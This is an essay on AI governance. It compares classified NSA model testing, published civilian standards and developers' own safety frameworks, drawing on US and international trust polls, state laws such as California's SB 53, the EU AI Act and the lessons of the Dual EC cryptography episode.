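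A year earlier, the White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that the company's leaders believed what they said about the dangers. The draft does not fit Sacks's accusation very well, since a company trying to frighten Congress into strict rules would be unlikely to propose making officials prove an imminent catastrophe in court. It looks more like an ordinary company's attempt to get rules it could accept, whatever its leaders believe.

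Companies often send lawmakers draft bills, and Anthropic's engineers know things that congressional staff do not. Similarly, IBM knew more about ciphers than NIST did in the 1970s, and NIST was right to use IBM's design. But Anthropic proposed a test that requires an imminent catastrophe, which would be hard to meet for dangers that build up slowly or that only the developer can see. Critics could object only because somebody leaked the text. After they objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

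## Government-set and developer-set AI standards compared

Many Americans were suspicious of AI companies' proposals for regulation even before Anthropic's draft bill leaked. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43% of 1,690 US adults thought companies had designed such proposals mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. But people who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust the government.

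### Whom people say they trust

Verasight ran its survey less than a week after export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Verasight's own summary, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), reports that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic but leaves out the 56%. On a more general question, 49% wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes and 15% wanted AI companies to. Some people evidently want the government to decide even though they have no view on whether it would judge a particular model well.

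Respondents prefer independent experts to both government and developers when pollsters include them as an option. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative Gallup survey of US adults, who could choose more than one tester.

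| Survey | What people chose | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Verasight | Whom they trust more to judge one model | Not offered | 30% | 14% |

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a type of organisation, more than half preferred a multinational or public-private partnership. The paper treats "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some who chose it may have distrusted every option.

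Public preferences between government regulation of AI and self-regulation by technology firms vary by country. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, government authority led self-regulation by only about three percentage points, compared with a 12-point lead for safety over innovation.

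The wording of a question also matters. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 US adults about military AI and surveillance, conducted in February 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The main result, given in the title, is compatible with the other polls, since someone may want a company to be able to refuse the military and still not want it to grade its own safety tests.

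None of these surveys asked about the NSA or any other security agency setting or testing AI standards. The closest recent evidence is YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February poll of 1,063 US adult citizens. It found that 29% considered the NSA trustworthy, 29% considered it untrustworthy, and the rest chose neither or didn't know. The poll did not mention AI, and its list of agencies did not include NIST.

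*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various bodies, including the NSA, CIA and FBI, to develop AI in the public interest. About half had confidence in university researchers and the military, and slightly fewer had confidence in intelligence agencies. Zhang and Dafoe left the agencies out of a second question, about who should manage the development and use of AI, explaining that it had seemed inappropriate to ask both questions about every body. The NSA now has such a management role, but pollsters have not yet asked the public about it.

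### Why stated trust is a poor guide

In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which draws on the center's survey of 5,119 US adults. Between those dates, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Many respondents were probably judging the administration, since a change in the quality of the government's work would not obviously push the two parties in opposite directions.

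Most people also know little about the rules. Researchers questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that 83% were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country. The same share said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that followed international standards. People who have never seen a standard cannot tell a good one from a bad one, so a label could win their trust even for a bad standard such as Dual EC, which was part of a US federal standard for eight years.

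The preference for independent experts is sensible, but respondents may have imagined more independence than reviewers such as METR have in practice.

Polls are better evidence of what people would accept. In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful models before release, though the survey offered no neutral answer. Support is also bipartisan. ARI (2026) found that 85% of Republican voters favoured independent security audits of advanced AI companies.

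### The same four questions

A classified government test, a published government standard and a developer's framework have different weaknesses. In this table, a "published government standard" means one from a civilian body that explains its methods and reports results, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Question | Classified test by a security agency | Published standard from a civilian body | Developer's framework |
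|---|---|---|---|
| Does the author gain from a flaw? | Yes, if labelling too many models gives the agency early access to them | Not directly, but politicians or companies may put pressure on it | Yes, if missing a danger lets the company sell a model sooner |
| Can outsiders check it? | Only people with clearances | They can check the method and repeat any public tasks | They can read the framework but only some of the evidence |
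| Who controls changes? | The agency, without public notice | The civilian body, usually after public comments | The company |
| What happens when someone finds a fault? | No public appeal process | Critics can publish the fault and press for a correction | Critics can publish it, but the company decides whether to act |

The agency and the developer gain from opposite mistakes, so outsiders could learn a good deal from their disagreements if both had to publish their reasons. In private they may find a shared interest, because a company with government contracts and an agency with a new hacking tool could both prefer not to publicize what the tool can do.

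A civilian body does best on the questions in the table, but it can easily lose its independence. White House officials, for example, told CAISI to stop publishing.

### One model under three systems

Suppose a developer trains a model that may be able to find software flaws at scale. Testers give it 40 hacking tasks, and it solves 26, which is above the threshold of 24 for special treatment.

In the classified test, the NSA's director labels the model as covered under Executive Order 14409. The developer and the trusted partners who later get early access learn of the label, but the public may never be told. If the tasks omit an important kind of attack, only someone with a clearance can point it out. The partners can begin repairs only after the government's period of access. If the model had scored 22 through bad luck, it could have gone on sale without the label, and outsiders would not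 have known how close it came to receiving it.

Under a published standard, a civilian institute reports the score, its scoring rules and some of the tasks. A statistician can work out that a score of 26 is consistent with a true success rate of about 50% to 78%. The threshold is 60%, so the result doesn't establish whether the model is above or below it. When outside researchers get access, they can repeat the public tasks with better tools. If the model then does much better, the institute has to explain why it missed this. But a published report cannot delay a release by itself, and Britain's institute has no power to order a delay. Thieves may also learn from the report which model is worth stealing.

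Under a developer's framework, the response to a test result depends on which company built the model. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking, while Anthropic's does not. The company's staff know the result first, and its leaders decide on safeguards and release. The public normally gets a summary. An outside evaluator might contradict that summary, but only after the company has granted access, and possibly only in a redacted report.

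Once the model is on sale, paying customers can test it, so outsiders have a check on all three systems, but by then a mistake may already have helped criminals.

### State laws on developers' frameworks

Some American states have begun turning developers' promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain why it made the change. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

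This improves two of the answers in the table. Outsiders can see when a framework changes, and the state can punish a company for breaking its commitments. But the law lets the developer set the thresholds. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Such a company might worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

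Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company with a weak one, much as the laboratories that certified products containing Dual EC checked them against a flawed standard. If auditors can also say that a threshold is too high or a test too easy, they would give the public information that it cannot get from the framework alone.

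The process around a classified test could also become more open. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. The NSA's test could stay secret, but a hospital network or power company that didn't get early access could see whether officials had followed the criteria.

### Europe's code and its committees

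The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Developers that sign its safety chapter write their own frameworks, as they do in California, but also send them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, along with reports on their models. The code also generally calls for outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must comply with the Act another way.

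Regulators can therefore question a developer's evidence even when the public sees only a summary. They can also impose larger fines than American states can. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

For high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which the Commission asks European standards bodies to write. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, handles most of the AI standards.

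Critics object that industry dominates this committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. Companies can pay an engineer to attend years of meetings, which few charities can afford. Industry influence matters more here than it would for an ordinary voluntary standard, because a weak clause could become an accepted way of complying with the law.

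Supporters reply that people who build AI systems know which requirements are workable. National standards bodies vote on the final text, and the Commission can refuse to give it legal effect. These are real safeguards, but they apply only after a committee has drafted the text. NIST also could have rejected Dual EC but didn't, partly because it relied on the experts who had designed it. The Commission would need its own experts to notice what a committee had left out.

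The process has also been slow. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Delays in writing the standards were part of the reason.

### Would other countries accept an American test?

A company that sells AI abroad would like to test a model once and have every government accept the result. An NSA test is badly suited to this. ISO delegates could study the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers and try to break them, but many still opposed the ciphers because the agency would not fully explain its design choices. Foreign officials who saw only the result of a classified AI test would have even less evidence for judging the model.

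Public opinion abroad would not help an NSA certificate. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, as dev.ua reports. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) adds that people tended to trust their own countries most. Majorities in some countries, including Israel, Nigeria, India and Kenya, did trust American regulation, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Pew asked about regulation in general, so these figures are only indirect evidence about an NSA certificate.

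Governments may also take a different view from their citizens. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the NSA, which could show them results that it hides from everyone else. Other governments might accept a test if they lacked the means to run their own.

Hickok also argues that few foreign businesses will want to depend heavily on AI models that could be "unplugged overnight". The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed that this risk is real. Even a perfectly accurate NSA test would not remove it, because the worry is about who controls access to the models.

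In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen suggests that any industry body set up under the White House Accord should quickly give allies a forum that includes Britain's AI Security Institute. The forum would let allies question the standards early, but they would be more reassured if they could also run their own tests on the models.

### The case for each, and the limits of the comparison

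Supporters of government testing can argue that a public agency has no model to sell. It may know from intelligence reports what foreign hackers are trying to do, and it can compare models from rival companies that would not show them to each other. A government can also make every company delay a release, whereas a company that delays alone may lose customers to a less cautious one. These are good reasons for the government to have the final say on the most dangerous AI abilities.

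Developers can reply that they have a model for months before any agency does and can test it throughout training. They also know which tools and instructions bring out its best performance. Their frameworks are public, unlike the White House's, and they do not spy on foreign governments. These are strong reasons to make developers do much of the testing, but weak reasons to let them choose the threshold as well, since a company can understand its model without knowing how much risk other people should bear.

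Experience with cryptography supports separating these jobs, but it is less helpful on how outsiders should do the checking. Outsiders have everything they need to attack a cipher once it is published, but to run a published AI test they also need the model. Access to a commercial version may not be enough, because the developer can add filters that hide what the model could do without them. Opening up AI standards therefore requires giving reviewers access to models as well as publishing the text.

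A late check is also less useful for an AI model than for a cryptographic standard. Claude traced the NIST seeds 29 years after the NSA generated most of them, and the answer was still useful because people were still using the curves. A verdict on an AI model may be out of date within months. Releasing a test's tasks years later could show whether the testers had been honest, but too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model.

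In one respect, though, disagreement about AI tests causes fewer problems than disagreement about ciphers. Computers have to use the same cipher to communicate, so a country that rejects a popular one loses some compatibility. Governments can test the same model in different ways without this problem. If Germany doubts the NSA's verdict, it can run its own test, provided the developer is willing and legally free to hand over the model.
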